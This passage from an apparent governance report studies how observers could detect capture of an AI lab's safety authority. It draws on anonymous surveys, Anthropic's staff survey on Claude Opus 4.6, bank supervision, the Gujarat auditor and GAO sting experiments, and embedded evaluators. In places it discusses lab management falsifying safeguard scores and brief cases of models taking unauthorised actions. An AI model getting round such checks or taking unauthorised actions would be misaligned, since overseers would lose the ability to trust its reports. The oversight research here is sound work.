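Suppose the board also investigates 20% of the time when nobody has complained. A manager who threatened to punish an employee if the board investigated would then have to punish her one time in five even when she stayed silent. Retaliation is risky, since the employee might sue or take what she knows to a newspaper, so the manager may have to make a smaller threat or give up misbehaving. The employee can also complain more safely, because an investigation no longer proves that she complained.

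A board that acts too reliably on complaints will therefore stop receiving them. In the model, as long as the manager's conduct doesn't change, an employee's willingness to complain depends only on the ratio between how often the board investigates after a complaint and how often it investigates without one. A board could start by investigating 50% of the time after a complaint and 10% of the time without one, a ratio of five. Once employees were willing to speak, it could double both rates and keep the same ratio. If complaints then fell, the board could infer that the manager's conduct had improved.

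Promises of anonymity protect informants less when few people know the secret. As Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out, if two police officers are on patrol and one misbehaves, the other is the only possible informant. The staff who support a nine-member authority might be nearly as easy to identify, and legal protection for whistleblowers won't help an employee who can't prove why she lost her job. A lab could give its staff better cover by holding routine, unannounced inspections, because some investigations would then start without a complaint.

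### Protecting the people who answer

A survey can provide the same kind of cover by making it impossible to tell whether a particular "yes" is real. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) compares the main ways to do this.

The oldest of these methods is **randomised response**, which dates from 1965. In one version, each employee privately rolls a die. If it lands on 1 or 2, she answers "yes" regardless of the truth, and otherwise she answers honestly. Suppose 90 employees answer a question about improper pressure, and 48 say yes. About 30 employees should have rolled a 1 or 2 and said yes for that reason, which leaves 18 yes answers from the 60 who answered honestly. The estimated rate is 18/60, or 30%.

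The method fails if employees don't follow the instructions. Someone who has felt no pressure may refuse to say yes even when her roll requires it. Suppose 27 of the 90 employees have felt pressure and all of them say yes, but everyone else says no whatever they roll. Then 27 people say yes, fewer than the 30 expected from the die alone, and the calculation gives an impossible rate of −5%. Worse, every "yes" is now genuine, so those who gave one lose their protection. Boudreau and colleagues cite research that found such disobedience to be common, and a laboratory experiment in which the protection collapsed over time.

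In a **list experiment**, the researcher randomly divides staff into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus "A manager has pressed me to change a safety finding." Each employee reports only how many statements are true for her. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of the second group must have counted the extra statement. But employees still control their answers, so a manager could tell everyone to give the lowest plausible number.

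In **hard garbling**, the survey system does the randomizing instead of the employee. She answers yes or no, and the system records every "yes" as it is but changes a fixed share of the "no" answers to "yes". Managers also have to know this, or they may still punish people whose recorded answer is "yes".

If π is the share of "no" answers that the system changes, the researcher can recover the true rate of "yes" answers with the formula

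true rate = (recorded rate − π) / (1 − π).

Suppose 100 employees answer, 20 of them say "yes", and π is 20%. The system changes 16 of the 80 "no" answers to "yes", so it records 36 "yes" answers. The researcher sees only the 36 and calculates (0.36 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.20, the correct rate. If the records leak, a manager who finds an employee marked "yes" can be only 56% sure that the employee gave that answer, since 20 of the 36 did. Even if nobody had complained, the system would record about 20 complaints.

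If the system decides separately for each person, the number of changed answers varies by chance, which gives the estimate in this example a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Boudreau and colleagues reduce this error by fixing in advance how many people the system will mark "yes" whatever they say. Marking 20 of the 100 employees this way lowers the standard error to about 2 points.

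The improvement somewhat weakens protection. If a manager knows that the system has marked exactly two people in a team of ten as "yes", a third "yes" proves that somebody complained. Small groups are also hard to measure. If one of nine members answers "yes" and each "no" has an independent 20% chance of being changed to "yes", the standard error is about 1.4 people, which is larger than the one real "yes" the researcher is trying to detect. Hard garbling is therefore better suited to the lab's wider staff than to the authority's own members.

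### The garment-factory experiment

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling on workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers from an independent research institute telephoned workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually in the past year. The final sample was 2,245 workers, 63% of those they tried to recruit. Most of the rest never answered the phone.

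The researchers randomly assigned workers to ordinary questions or to hard garbling, in which the system recorded 20% of "no" answers as "yes". The interviewer told workers in the garbling group that the system would sometimes do this, so nobody who complained would be the only one recorded as complaining.

| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling |
| --- | --- | --- |
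| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 points (45%) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points (290%) |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points (271%) |

These are increases in estimated real complaints, after the researchers removed the artificial ones. They assigned questions to workers at random, so worse conduct by supervisors can't explain the difference. The ordinary survey had missed most of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to report with better protection. Two gentler measures had little reliable effect: chatting with workers about family and hobbies to gain their trust, and not asking which team they belonged to.

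The script for hard garbling also told workers that the system made it safe to report a problem. Boudreau and colleagues recognise that this reassurance might have persuaded some workers who didn't follow the details. The method depends on trust in whoever runs it. One interviewer ignored the procedure for entering answers, so the researchers had to discard about 100 interviews.

Among teams with at least one victim of sexual harassment, only 8% had a second, and the figure for threats was 17%. A company that waited for two matching complaints before investigating would miss most cases. A lab might face the same problem if a manager pressured only the employee who wrote the decisive report.

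The largest proportional effects were on the most sensitive questions. If a lab's staff consider it dangerous to admit that management controls the authority, an observer should take very little reassurance from an ordinary survey in which few of them say so. Harassment in a factory is very different from pressure on a safety reviewer, though, and nobody should expect complaints at an AI lab to triple.

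### How Anthropic surveys its staff

AI companies already use staff surveys in safety decisions, though to judge what a model can do rather than whether managers pressured reviewers. Anthropic included an "internal model use survey" in its assessment of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By February 2026, such a survey was central to an important decision.

Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. A model that crossed this threshold would need stronger safety documentation. Low scores on short tests would once have ruled this out, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the limits of that range, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

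Five of the 16 participants at first gave answers suggesting that the model might meet the threshold. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of the five never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer.

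The lowest option on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought there was a 45% chance had to give the same answer as one who thought there was none. METR considered this a significant flaw. It also criticised the wording, because the survey opened with a statement that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher danger level in or out, and its most important table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and an option for a chance below 1%.

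Following up on only the alarming answers can bias a survey even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose a fifth of respondents misread the question and would change their answer if asked again. Contacting the five who saw a risk would leave four. But if Anthropic had also contacted the other 11, about two of them would have switched to seeing a risk, making about six in total. A lab could avoid this bias by following up with everyone or with a random sample.

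METR regarded the follow-up itself as a minor issue. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but based that judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any important field. Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead on the basis of an employee survey, but added in *Claude Opus 4.6* that every other company's system was worse.

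Anthropic had also committed to writing the extra safety report whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so less depended on the survey's result. The survey is therefore poor evidence of captured assent, but it illustrates how the people who want an answer can affect it through the options, the wording and the choice of whom to ask twice.

Two months later, Anthropic assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argued that this didn't even double the pace of AI progress, because testing new ideas also takes computing power. The company investigated employees' claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself, and found that each contribution was real but smaller or different than they had first thought. It acknowledged that investigating only the positive claims created some selection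 bias. It concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that the model had not crossed the threshold, and gave its staff's daily experience as the main reason.

Outside evaluators could run such surveys instead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists interviews, questionnaires and access to messaging channels among the methods available to evaluators who work inside a lab. The paper gives priority to the security and behaviour of AI systems, but the same evaluators could also ask safety staff about pressure, carry out the hard garbling and keep the original answers from management.

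### Resignations and public statements

An employee who speaks publicly under her own name gives up the protection of a survey but can explain what she saw in far more detail. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, warned Boeing's leaders about the pace of production in 2018, before the first crash, and recommended a temporary halt. He later testified to Congress. The House committee found no evidence that the specific production problems he identified had contributed to either crash, but it thought his account showed that the company put production first.

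Pierson also gave the FAA a list of people to interview. According to Pierson, the agency took five months to interview Pierson and still hadn't contacted the person at the top of the list six months later. Testimony is most valuable when somebody follows it up, so an observer who hears that officials have "looked into" a complaint should find out whom they spoke to.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe public statements made by two Anthropic researchers in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned and said that the labs were racing towards self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

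Both men knew the work first-hand, and neither had an obvious financial reason to make the company look bad. Hubinger's statement is especially interesting because he leads the team that reviews and criticises Anthropic's reports on its models' dangerous capabilities. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues report them, the two men's warnings concern the dangers of the technology and the race to build it, and neither man accuses management of dictating the result of a particular review. A researcher could agree with both warnings and still think the company's safety decisions were honest.

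Public statements also have a selection problem, because outsiders hear from the few employees who decide to speak, and journalists have little reason to interview the ones who think all is well. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of resigning in public protest in a given year if the safety authority is independent, and a three in 1,000 chance if it is captured. The chance of at least one protest resignation that year is 63% if the authority is independent and 95% if it is captured, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. An observer who initially puts the chance of capture at 20% should therefore raise it to just 27% if she learns only that at least one employee resigned in protest. If she learns that exactly one did, she should lower it from 20% to about 9%, because a captured authority would usually lead to more than one such resignation.

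Three or more resignations in one year would raise the same 20% suspicion to 64%, if the employees decided separately. But colleagues often discuss whether to resign, and one resignation may prompt others. An observer should give more weight to several people from different teams who describe the same event, especially if they did so before hearing each other's accounts.

A lab's treatment of critics who stay provides a different kind of evidence. If Hubinger keeps his job and influence, other employees may conclude that they can speak up too, and their silence will then be slightly stronger evidence that they agree. If a lab moves such a critic to unimportant work, the next staff survey that finds no dissent will be weaker evidence of agreement.

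### Innocent reasons for discontent and contentment

Employees may be unhappy for reasons that have little to do with capture. A safety team that earns less than other engineers at the lab, or gets less computing power, may describe its low status as pressure. A minority of staff may have wanted a lower danger threshold, argued for it fairly and lost. They will see the authority repeatedly approve models they would have stopped, and may sincerely report that management always gets its way.

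A survey can partly separate these explanations by asking about events. General dissatisfaction is less likely to affect answers to "Has a manager asked you to remove a test result from a submission in the past year?" than answers to "Do you feel pressure to approve models?" The first question would also detect a lab that deceives an honest authority. An observer could compare the answers of people who worked on management's favourite model with those of people who worked on less important ones. Low pay should make both groups unhappy, whereas pressure for a particular launch should show up mainly in the first group's answers.

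A survey could also look for captured assent by describing a recent approval and asking staff whether the authority would have refused if the safeguards had blocked 60 of 100 attacks instead of 97. Employees might guess wrong, but if most of those who worked on the submission doubted that the authority would ever have refused, that would be far more worrying than general complaints about morale.

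Contentment among staff can also be misleading, even when nobody has intimidated them. People tend to join a lab because they already believe in what it is doing, so they may approve of its decisions for reasons they had before seeing any evidence. Employees who own shares gain from a successful release, and may find it easy to believe that the release was safe.

Survey results can improve simply because critics leave. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 safety employees report undue pressure. Over the next year, 20 of those 40 leave, and the lab hires 20 replacements, only four of whom report pressure. The share reporting pressure falls from 40% to 24%, even though managers have behaved exactly as before. To detect this, the lab would have to publish staff turnover alongside the survey results and ask those who left the same questions. The best time to ask might be about a year after they leave, when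 they depend less on a reference from their old manager, though many may still own shares in the lab.

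## Second opinions, test cases and later outcomes

Employees can only guess whether the authority would have refused a worse submission. An observer can make a better estimate using evidence from outside the authority's own record. She can ask a second reviewer to judge the same model, send the authority a deliberately flawed submission, or watch what approved models do after release.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

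A comparison between two reviewers is usually hard to interpret because applicants choose their reviewer, so the more lenient one may simply have safer clients. American banking law avoids this problem for many state-chartered banks. Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns carrying out these banks' regular inspections, switching every 12 or 18 months whatever condition the bank is in. Congress wanted to reduce paperwork, but the rotation also created a natural experiment for researchers.

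*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the ratings that federal and state supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Both follow the same rules and rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) after each inspection. Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, which partly undid the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where supervisors probably have the most discretion.

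This shows that the two supervisors had different standards, but it doesn't rule out that the federal ones were too harsh. Later events suggest that the state supervisors were too soft. A bank was more likely to get into severe trouble if federal supervisors had previously rated it worse than state supervisors had, and a one-standard-deviation increase in that gap went with a 40% higher likelihood. This measure of trouble is a little circular, because a "problem bank" is one that supervisors themselves have rated 4 or 5. But states with more lenient supervisors also had more actual bank failures.

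Leniency can have causes other than capture. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether state supervisors were lenient because they wanted to protect the local economy, lacked the resources to find problems, or had come under the banks' influence. State supervisors were about 50% more lenient, relative to federal ones, when local unemployment was one standard deviation higher. They were less lenient in states that spent more of their budget on training or had more experienced examiners. Measures of corruption in state government did not predict leniency. Examiners in lenient states were also less likely to move to jobs in finance, the opposite of what we would expect if they were doing favours for future employers.

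Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as the cause. In an earlier version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had named regulatory capture as a partial explanation. The later conclusion is better supported, but a state's general level of corruption is a crude measure of what its banks can get from their supervisors. State supervisors were particularly lenient with large banks, which pay them higher fees. Large banks are also harder to understand and more important to local employment, so this result fits all three explanations. By Carpenter and Moss's standards, the study has good evidence of lax supervision but no evidence of intent.

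A joint lab could have an outside panel review every submission without knowing what the authority decided. Suppose the two disagree about eight of 24 models, and the panel is stricter on seven of them. If neither were generally stricter, the chance of the panel being stricter at least seven times would be about 3.5%. The observer could then conclude that the authority was probably more lenient, and look for the reason. The gap should be largest for the most complicated models if the authority's members lacked expertise, and for the models management most wanted to release if management had captured them.

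It would be better for both panels to review every model than to take turns. Federal and state supervisors both oversaw some banks in every period until they began to alternate. After the change, those banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed, and they reported fewer bad loans. In effect, the lenient supervisor had weakened the strict one's oversight. Banks also seemed to adjust their accounts in the six months before a federal inspection, and a lab that knew which panel was coming could prepare in the same way.

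### Auditors who expect a second visit

A second opinion is worth little if the lab chooses and pays the person who gives it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories have to hire private auditors to measure their emissions.

Plants chose their auditors and paid them directly, under rules that looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

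The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The colleges also visited some plants under the old system, where auditors had no warning that anyone would check.

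Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of plants had levels of suspended particulates, an air pollutant, just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it). The colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were.

The auditors' reports are a clear case of bunching. The colleges' readings were widely spread, so the auditors had probably invented many of their figures. If plants had spent just enough on pollution control to comply, or the regulator had set the limit where most plants could barely meet it, the colleges' readings would have bunched too. The auditors also reported fewer plants with very low pollution than the colleges found, perhaps because it was cheaper to write down a passing figure than to measure a good one.

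The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants, and the plants then polluted less. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest firms. But auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' checks. Duflo and colleagues tested the changes only as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, but they expect each to be weaker alone. Higher pay, for example, would not stop a plant from bribing an auditor whom nobody checked.

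An observer who suspects a lab because so many of its safeguards score 95 or 96 against a threshold of 95 could use the same method. An outside body would choose the evaluators, pay them from a common fund and have another team repeat a random fifth of the tests. If the lab had falsified one result, the second team would have a 20% chance of repeating that test. The chance of repeating at least one falsified test would rise to about 49% with three false results (1 − 0.8³) and 89% with ten.

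AI safety test results vary more than most physical measurements, because a model can respond differently each time and human attackers improve with practice. If a test first gave a score of 96, a 93 on the repeat would mean very little, but a 60 would need an explanation.

### A fictitious medical experiment

Second opinions and repeated tests still depend on what a lab happens to submit. A test case is a submission with a known flaw, sent to see whether the authority catches it. It comes close to the counterfactual test described earlier, because the members must judge the kind of bad evidence they might otherwise never see.

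The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, used this method on institutional review boards, the committees that must approve many medical experiments on people before they begin. Kutz (2009) reported in *Human Subjects Research* that investigators invented a company, a researcher and a product called Adhesiabloc, which was supposed to help women heal after surgery. They sent a plan for studying it to three independent boards.

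The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the record of a 2009 hearing, describes the plan, in which surgeons were to pour a litre of the product into the patient's abdomen. According to the subcommittee's chairman, GAO had based the plan on a real study of a product that the FDA withdrew after deaths and infections. The investigators therefore had good reason to think that a careful board should refuse.

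Two of the three boards refused to approve the study. An employee of one called the plan "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, a company named Coast IRB, asked for a simpler consent form and then approved the study by seven votes to none. Its minutes described the product as "probably very safe".

The investigators had falsely told Coast that the FDA had cleared the product for sale. Coast did not check, although a search of the FDA's public database would have found no record of the clearance. The doctor primarily responsible for the review recommended approval, and the chair voted for it without reading the full plan. Coast normally voted within 48 hours of sending members a plan.

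A news report reproduced by the blog dengnianwang (2009) said that Coast had rejected only one of the 356 proposals it reviewed over five years, an approval rate of 99.7%, slightly lower than the surveillance court's. The test showed that Coast would approve a dangerous study based on nonexistent evidence. The approval rate alone would have been weak grounds for an accusation.

Five months after the approval, the House committee asked Coast for documents about the study. Coast's staff then worked out within hours that the study was fake, so they could have checked it before approving it. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported that GAO passed its findings to the FDA, which determined that Coast had broken several rules that protect research subjects.

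Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, objected at the hearing that GAO had tested only three boards and asked why it had not tried 40 or 50. This is a fair objection to general claims about review boards, especially as GAO picked three with relatively light paperwork, but it does little to excuse Coast's vote. None of the three boards, including the careful ones, questioned the researcher's forged medical licence.

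The test found negligence, which isn't the same as capture. Coast competed for customers on speed and had sent out coupons for free reviews, so it had a reason to please any applicant, even a stranger. An authority captured by a lab's management might do much better on the same test, because it could refuse a stranger's bad submission when nobody powerful wanted it approved.

### Could somebody test a lab's authority?

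A test case could detect capture only if it looked like a model that management wants to release. An outsider could hardly invent such a model, because the authority's members would know the lab's teams and projects. Altering a real submission would be easier.

Suppose a model's safeguards blocked 97 of 100 attacks. An outside body could give the true report to a third party for safekeeping, then change the figure to 60 in the copy sent to the authority's members. If the members approved the altered report, the outside body would reveal the change before the approval took effect. It could also send the altered report to a second panel. If that panel also missed the problem, the test might have been too hard.

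Management would be the main difficulty. If managers knew about the test, they could warn the members, or they might stop pressing for approval, which would remove the pressure the test was meant to measure. If they didn't know, they might notice the wrong figure and correct it, as honest managers should. The outside body would probably need help from a few of the employees who prepare the report, and those employees would have to keep the test secret from their own managers.

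A well-designed test could still be very informative. If an independent authority missed 10% of planted flaws and a captured one missed 90%, a single miss would raise an observer's suspicion of capture from 20% to 69%. But this calculation ignores negligent authorities, which would miss the flaw too. A second submission with a planted flaw, for a model that management cared little about, could help distinguish negligence from capture. Negligent members would probably approve it as well, but captured members would have no reason to.

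Test cases would take up review time, and members might resent the deception. The worst danger is that members would mistake a real alarming result for another test. The authority's rules should therefore require them to treat every result as real until the outside body says otherwise. With eight submissions a year, one test a year may be enough.

Openly announced exercises would avoid most of these problems. Evaluators could give members an invented report and ask what they would decide. This would test whether members can recognise a dangerous model, but not whether they would refuse one their chief executive badly wanted.

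### What happens after approval

Researchers sometimes use an outcome test to look for bias in decisions such as bank lending. If a bank demands more from one group of applicants than from another, borrowers from that group should default less often. Similarly, if a safety authority is more lenient with management's favourite models, the favourites it approves should cause more problems than the other models it approves.

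The test has a serious flaw. Bias affects only the marginal cases, but the average also includes easy cases that any reviewer would have approved, so it can hide how the authority judged the marginal ones. In the invented example below, the authority accepts a higher risk for management's favourites, but most of these are minor updates that are clearly safe.

| Approved models | Highest risk accepted | Share that are clearly safe (1% risk) | Share at the highest accepted risk | Average risk |
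| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Management's favourites | 8% | 90% | 10% | 1.7% |
| Other models | 5% | 50% | 50% | 3.0% |

The favourites cause fewer problems on average even though the authority was more lenient with them. An honest authority that used the same 5% limit for both groups could also look biased, because the favourites would cause more problems if they included more difficult cases.

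A second panel can also help identify the marginal models, since these are likely to be the ones on which it disagrees with the authority. Agarwal and colleagues similarly checked what later happened to banks that federal supervisors had rated worse than state supervisors had. An observer of a lab could follow the models that the authority approved but the second panel would have halted. If these caused no more trouble than other approved models, the second panel was probably too strict. Models that the authority halts for good cannot be checked this way, because nobody finds out what they would have done.

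Outcomes are least useful for the disasters that matter most. Suppose none of the authority's 24 approved models has caused a catastrophe. If each approval had the same independent probability *p* of leading to one, the chance of a clean record would be (1 − *p*)²⁴. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

At 95% confidence, 24 approvals without a catastrophe are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. Bringing that limit below 1% would take 299 approvals without a catastrophe, or about 37 years at eight a year. The researchers who studied hurried drug approvals had hundreds of drugs to compare and still could only roughly estimate the effect of hurrying on safety withdrawals.

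A clean record is also weak evidence of independence. If 2% of a captured authority's approvals let through a catastrophic model, compared with 0.1% of an independent one's, an observer who initially put the chance of capture at 20% would still put it at about 14% after 24 approvals without a catastrophe.

An observer can learn more from smaller problems. Agarwal and colleagues looked at problem banks partly because bank failures were too rare. At an AI lab, an observer could count cases in which outsiders got past a safeguard or a model took an unauthorised action. The authority could make these counts more informative by publishing a forecast with each approval, such as that no more than five of 100 new attacks would succeed in the first three months. If the actual number were repeatedly 20, either the tests were poor or somebody had made the models look safer than they were.

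Minor incidents are an imperfect guide to the risk of catastrophe. A model that often misbehaves in minor ways may not be capable of serious harm, and the most dangerous model may be one the lab uses only internally, so outsiders would see no incidents.

### Evaluators inside the lab

To repeat tests or follow internal incidents, an outsider would need far more access than the public has. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a lab's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power and banking, but the practice is new in AI.

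Charnock and colleagues describe two early examples. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

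Both assessments were useful within their limits, but neither examined how a safety authority reaches its decisions. Both were also short. In three weeks, an evaluator might see one release review at most, and she could easily miss the meeting at which management asked for a different answer.

Dario Amodei has since said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, which Charnock and colleagues describe as an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and the company announced the first phase in November 2026. These commitments are voluntary, so each company still has a great deal of power over which evaluators come in and what they see.

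Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, recommend terms that would limit this power. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The lab should also give them any further information they ask for, or explain its specific reason for refusing. Assessments should be continuous, because a lab's models and safeguards change quickly.

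The evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations the company hasn't yet addressed. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affected their conclusions, much as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

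A senior employee would be responsible for responding to the evaluators' findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, evaluators should also be able to take particularly serious concerns to a government body if the company's governance has failed to deal with them.

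This procedure is sensible for a fault in a monitoring system. It would work badly if the evaluators were concerned that the oversight body itself was captured, since they would be reporting the problem to people who were part of it. A joint lab would need a reporting route that bypassed both management and the safety authority from the start. The route should lead to more than one government, in case a member state was responsible for the capture.

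The recommended assessments would also have to cover more than the security and behaviour of AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that include a company's safety decision-making, with access to governance records and staff interviews. An evaluator with that access could compare the first draft of a submission with the version that members received, sit in on their discussions, and check whether the published reasons were the ones that persuaded them.

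### Who would notice captured evaluators?

Evaluators who work in a lab for years may come to see its problems as its staff do. Bank supervisors can face the same risk. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, had offices inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs, according to CU Times' *N.Y. Fed Report Stirs Corporate CU Failures* (2014).

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong (Beim, 2014). Beim's report said a number of people thought supervisors had paid "excessive deference to banks" and so were less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

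PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reported that senior officers asked Beim to remove that remark from a footnote. Beim, who kept it in, said they gave no argument and were simply embarrassed.

One supervisor's remark can't establish that banks had captured the New York Fed. The report also recorded a more innocent explanation, quoted in CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). Some of the people Beim interviewed thought the supervisors who dealt with banks deferred to them because they lacked seniority, training, experience and confidence. Agarwal and colleagues found something similar about state supervisors, and more training might reduce this deference. But a lab can also influence an inexperienced evaluator more easily, so both explanations can be true.

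The supervisors' colleagues had noticed the problem, but no one put it in a report until an outsider, Beim, was allowed to interview them. Beim needed an invitation from the institution under study, which invited him only after a financial crisis. The public learned of the findings later still. Central Banking's *New York Fed consultant slams bank's ‘intensely deferential' regulatory culture* says they were published in 2010, whereas CU Times, citing the news organisation ProPublica, says the report emerged through a lawsuit by a former employee, Carmen Segarra. Segarra, who had secretly recorded meetings while working at the New York Fed, claimed that it had fired her for following Beim's recommendations. The New York Fed strongly denied that it had failed to change its culture.

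Someone should review an AI lab's evaluators regularly, not only when invited or after a disaster. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving in either direction between auditing and the AI industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor.

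Shopping for a reviewer is a real danger. In another part of its investigation, GAO advertised a fake review board whose president was a dog. A real company sent the board a research plan for approval. When asked why the company chose the board, its research coordinator mentioned the low price and quick turnaround.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that certification and waiting periods won't be enough if labs keep choosing and paying their evaluators. Gujarat's auditors already had to renew their certification and change clients every few years, and many of their reports were still false. Random assignment would be difficult in AI because few organisations can do this work yet. If only two or three can, their staff may know each other well and hope for contracts from the same labs.

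A second team could still repeat a random sample of the evaluators' work, including some interviews with the lab's staff. The colleges in Gujarat were good checkers because they never audited the plants they checked, so they had no business to lose by reporting what they found. For a joint lab, the second team could come from a university or a national AI safety institute that doesn't compete for the lab's contracts. If it found serious problems that the resident evaluators had repeatedly missed, the lab might have chosen weak evaluators, or good ones might have grown too close to the lab. The overseeing body could replace half of the resident team and see whether the newcomers reported the same problems as the second team.

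## Whether approvals follow member states or management

Evidence that a joint lab's safety authority is too lenient doesn't show whether management or a member state made it so, and the remedy depends on which is responsible. Fixed terms that management can't shorten, for instance, would do little to limit a government's influence over its nominee if it can promote or sideline her when she goes home.

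### The pattern each captor should leave

Managers care about launch dates, budgets and the careers of the people who lead projects. If they have captured the authority, it is likely to give its easiest reviews to the models that matter most to the lab, whichever member state gains from them.

A member state cares about what it gets out of the lab. Suppose each large project has a lead state, which supplies much of the money and staff and gets to use the model first. If that state has captured the authority, its projects should get easier reviews than others, especially at politically convenient times or when its nationals do the reviewing. Some reviewers may be on secondment, lent to the lab by a government that expects them back.

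| What the observer checks | Management capture | Capture by a member state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which submissions get easy reviews | The lab's flagship models | Models that the state leads, pays for or will use first |
| When approvals come | Before planned launches and budget decisions | Before the state's elections or summits, or while it holds the chair |
| Whose careers benefit | Leaders of approved projects | Seconded reviewers, after they return home |
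| Who does the lenient reviewing | Reviewers of any nationality | The state's nationals, or those of its allies |
| Which projects the authority halts | Few, and hardly ever the flagship | Possibly many, if rival states lead them |
| When the pattern ends | When the lab's leaders change | When the state's government changes or it loses its seat |

The two patterns will often overlap, because the state that pays most is likely to lead the flagship. The most informative submissions are those on which the state and management disagree. If the authority hurries through a state's military project that management regards as a distraction, management is unlikely to have captured the authority. The state is the more likely captor if the authority holds up the flagship for a minor fault just when that state wants a delay.

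A state may also use its influence sparingly. Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis*, argue that powerful states can informally pressure international lenders only selectively, because overuse would undermine the legitimacy that makes the lenders useful. A captured authority might therefore treat a state's routine projects like everyone else's and favor only the one or two that its government cares about most.

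### Security Council seats and IMF loans

Researchers have looked for this kind of influence in other international bodies, most thoroughly in the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF lends foreign currency to countries in economic difficulty, usually on condition that they change their policies. Each member's voting power on its board depends on the size of its economy, and in the 2000s the five largest shareholders held nearly 40% of the votes.

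These shareholders also care about votes in the United Nations Security Council, where ten countries hold temporary two-year seats. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) tests whether such a seat helps a country get a loan, using data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004.

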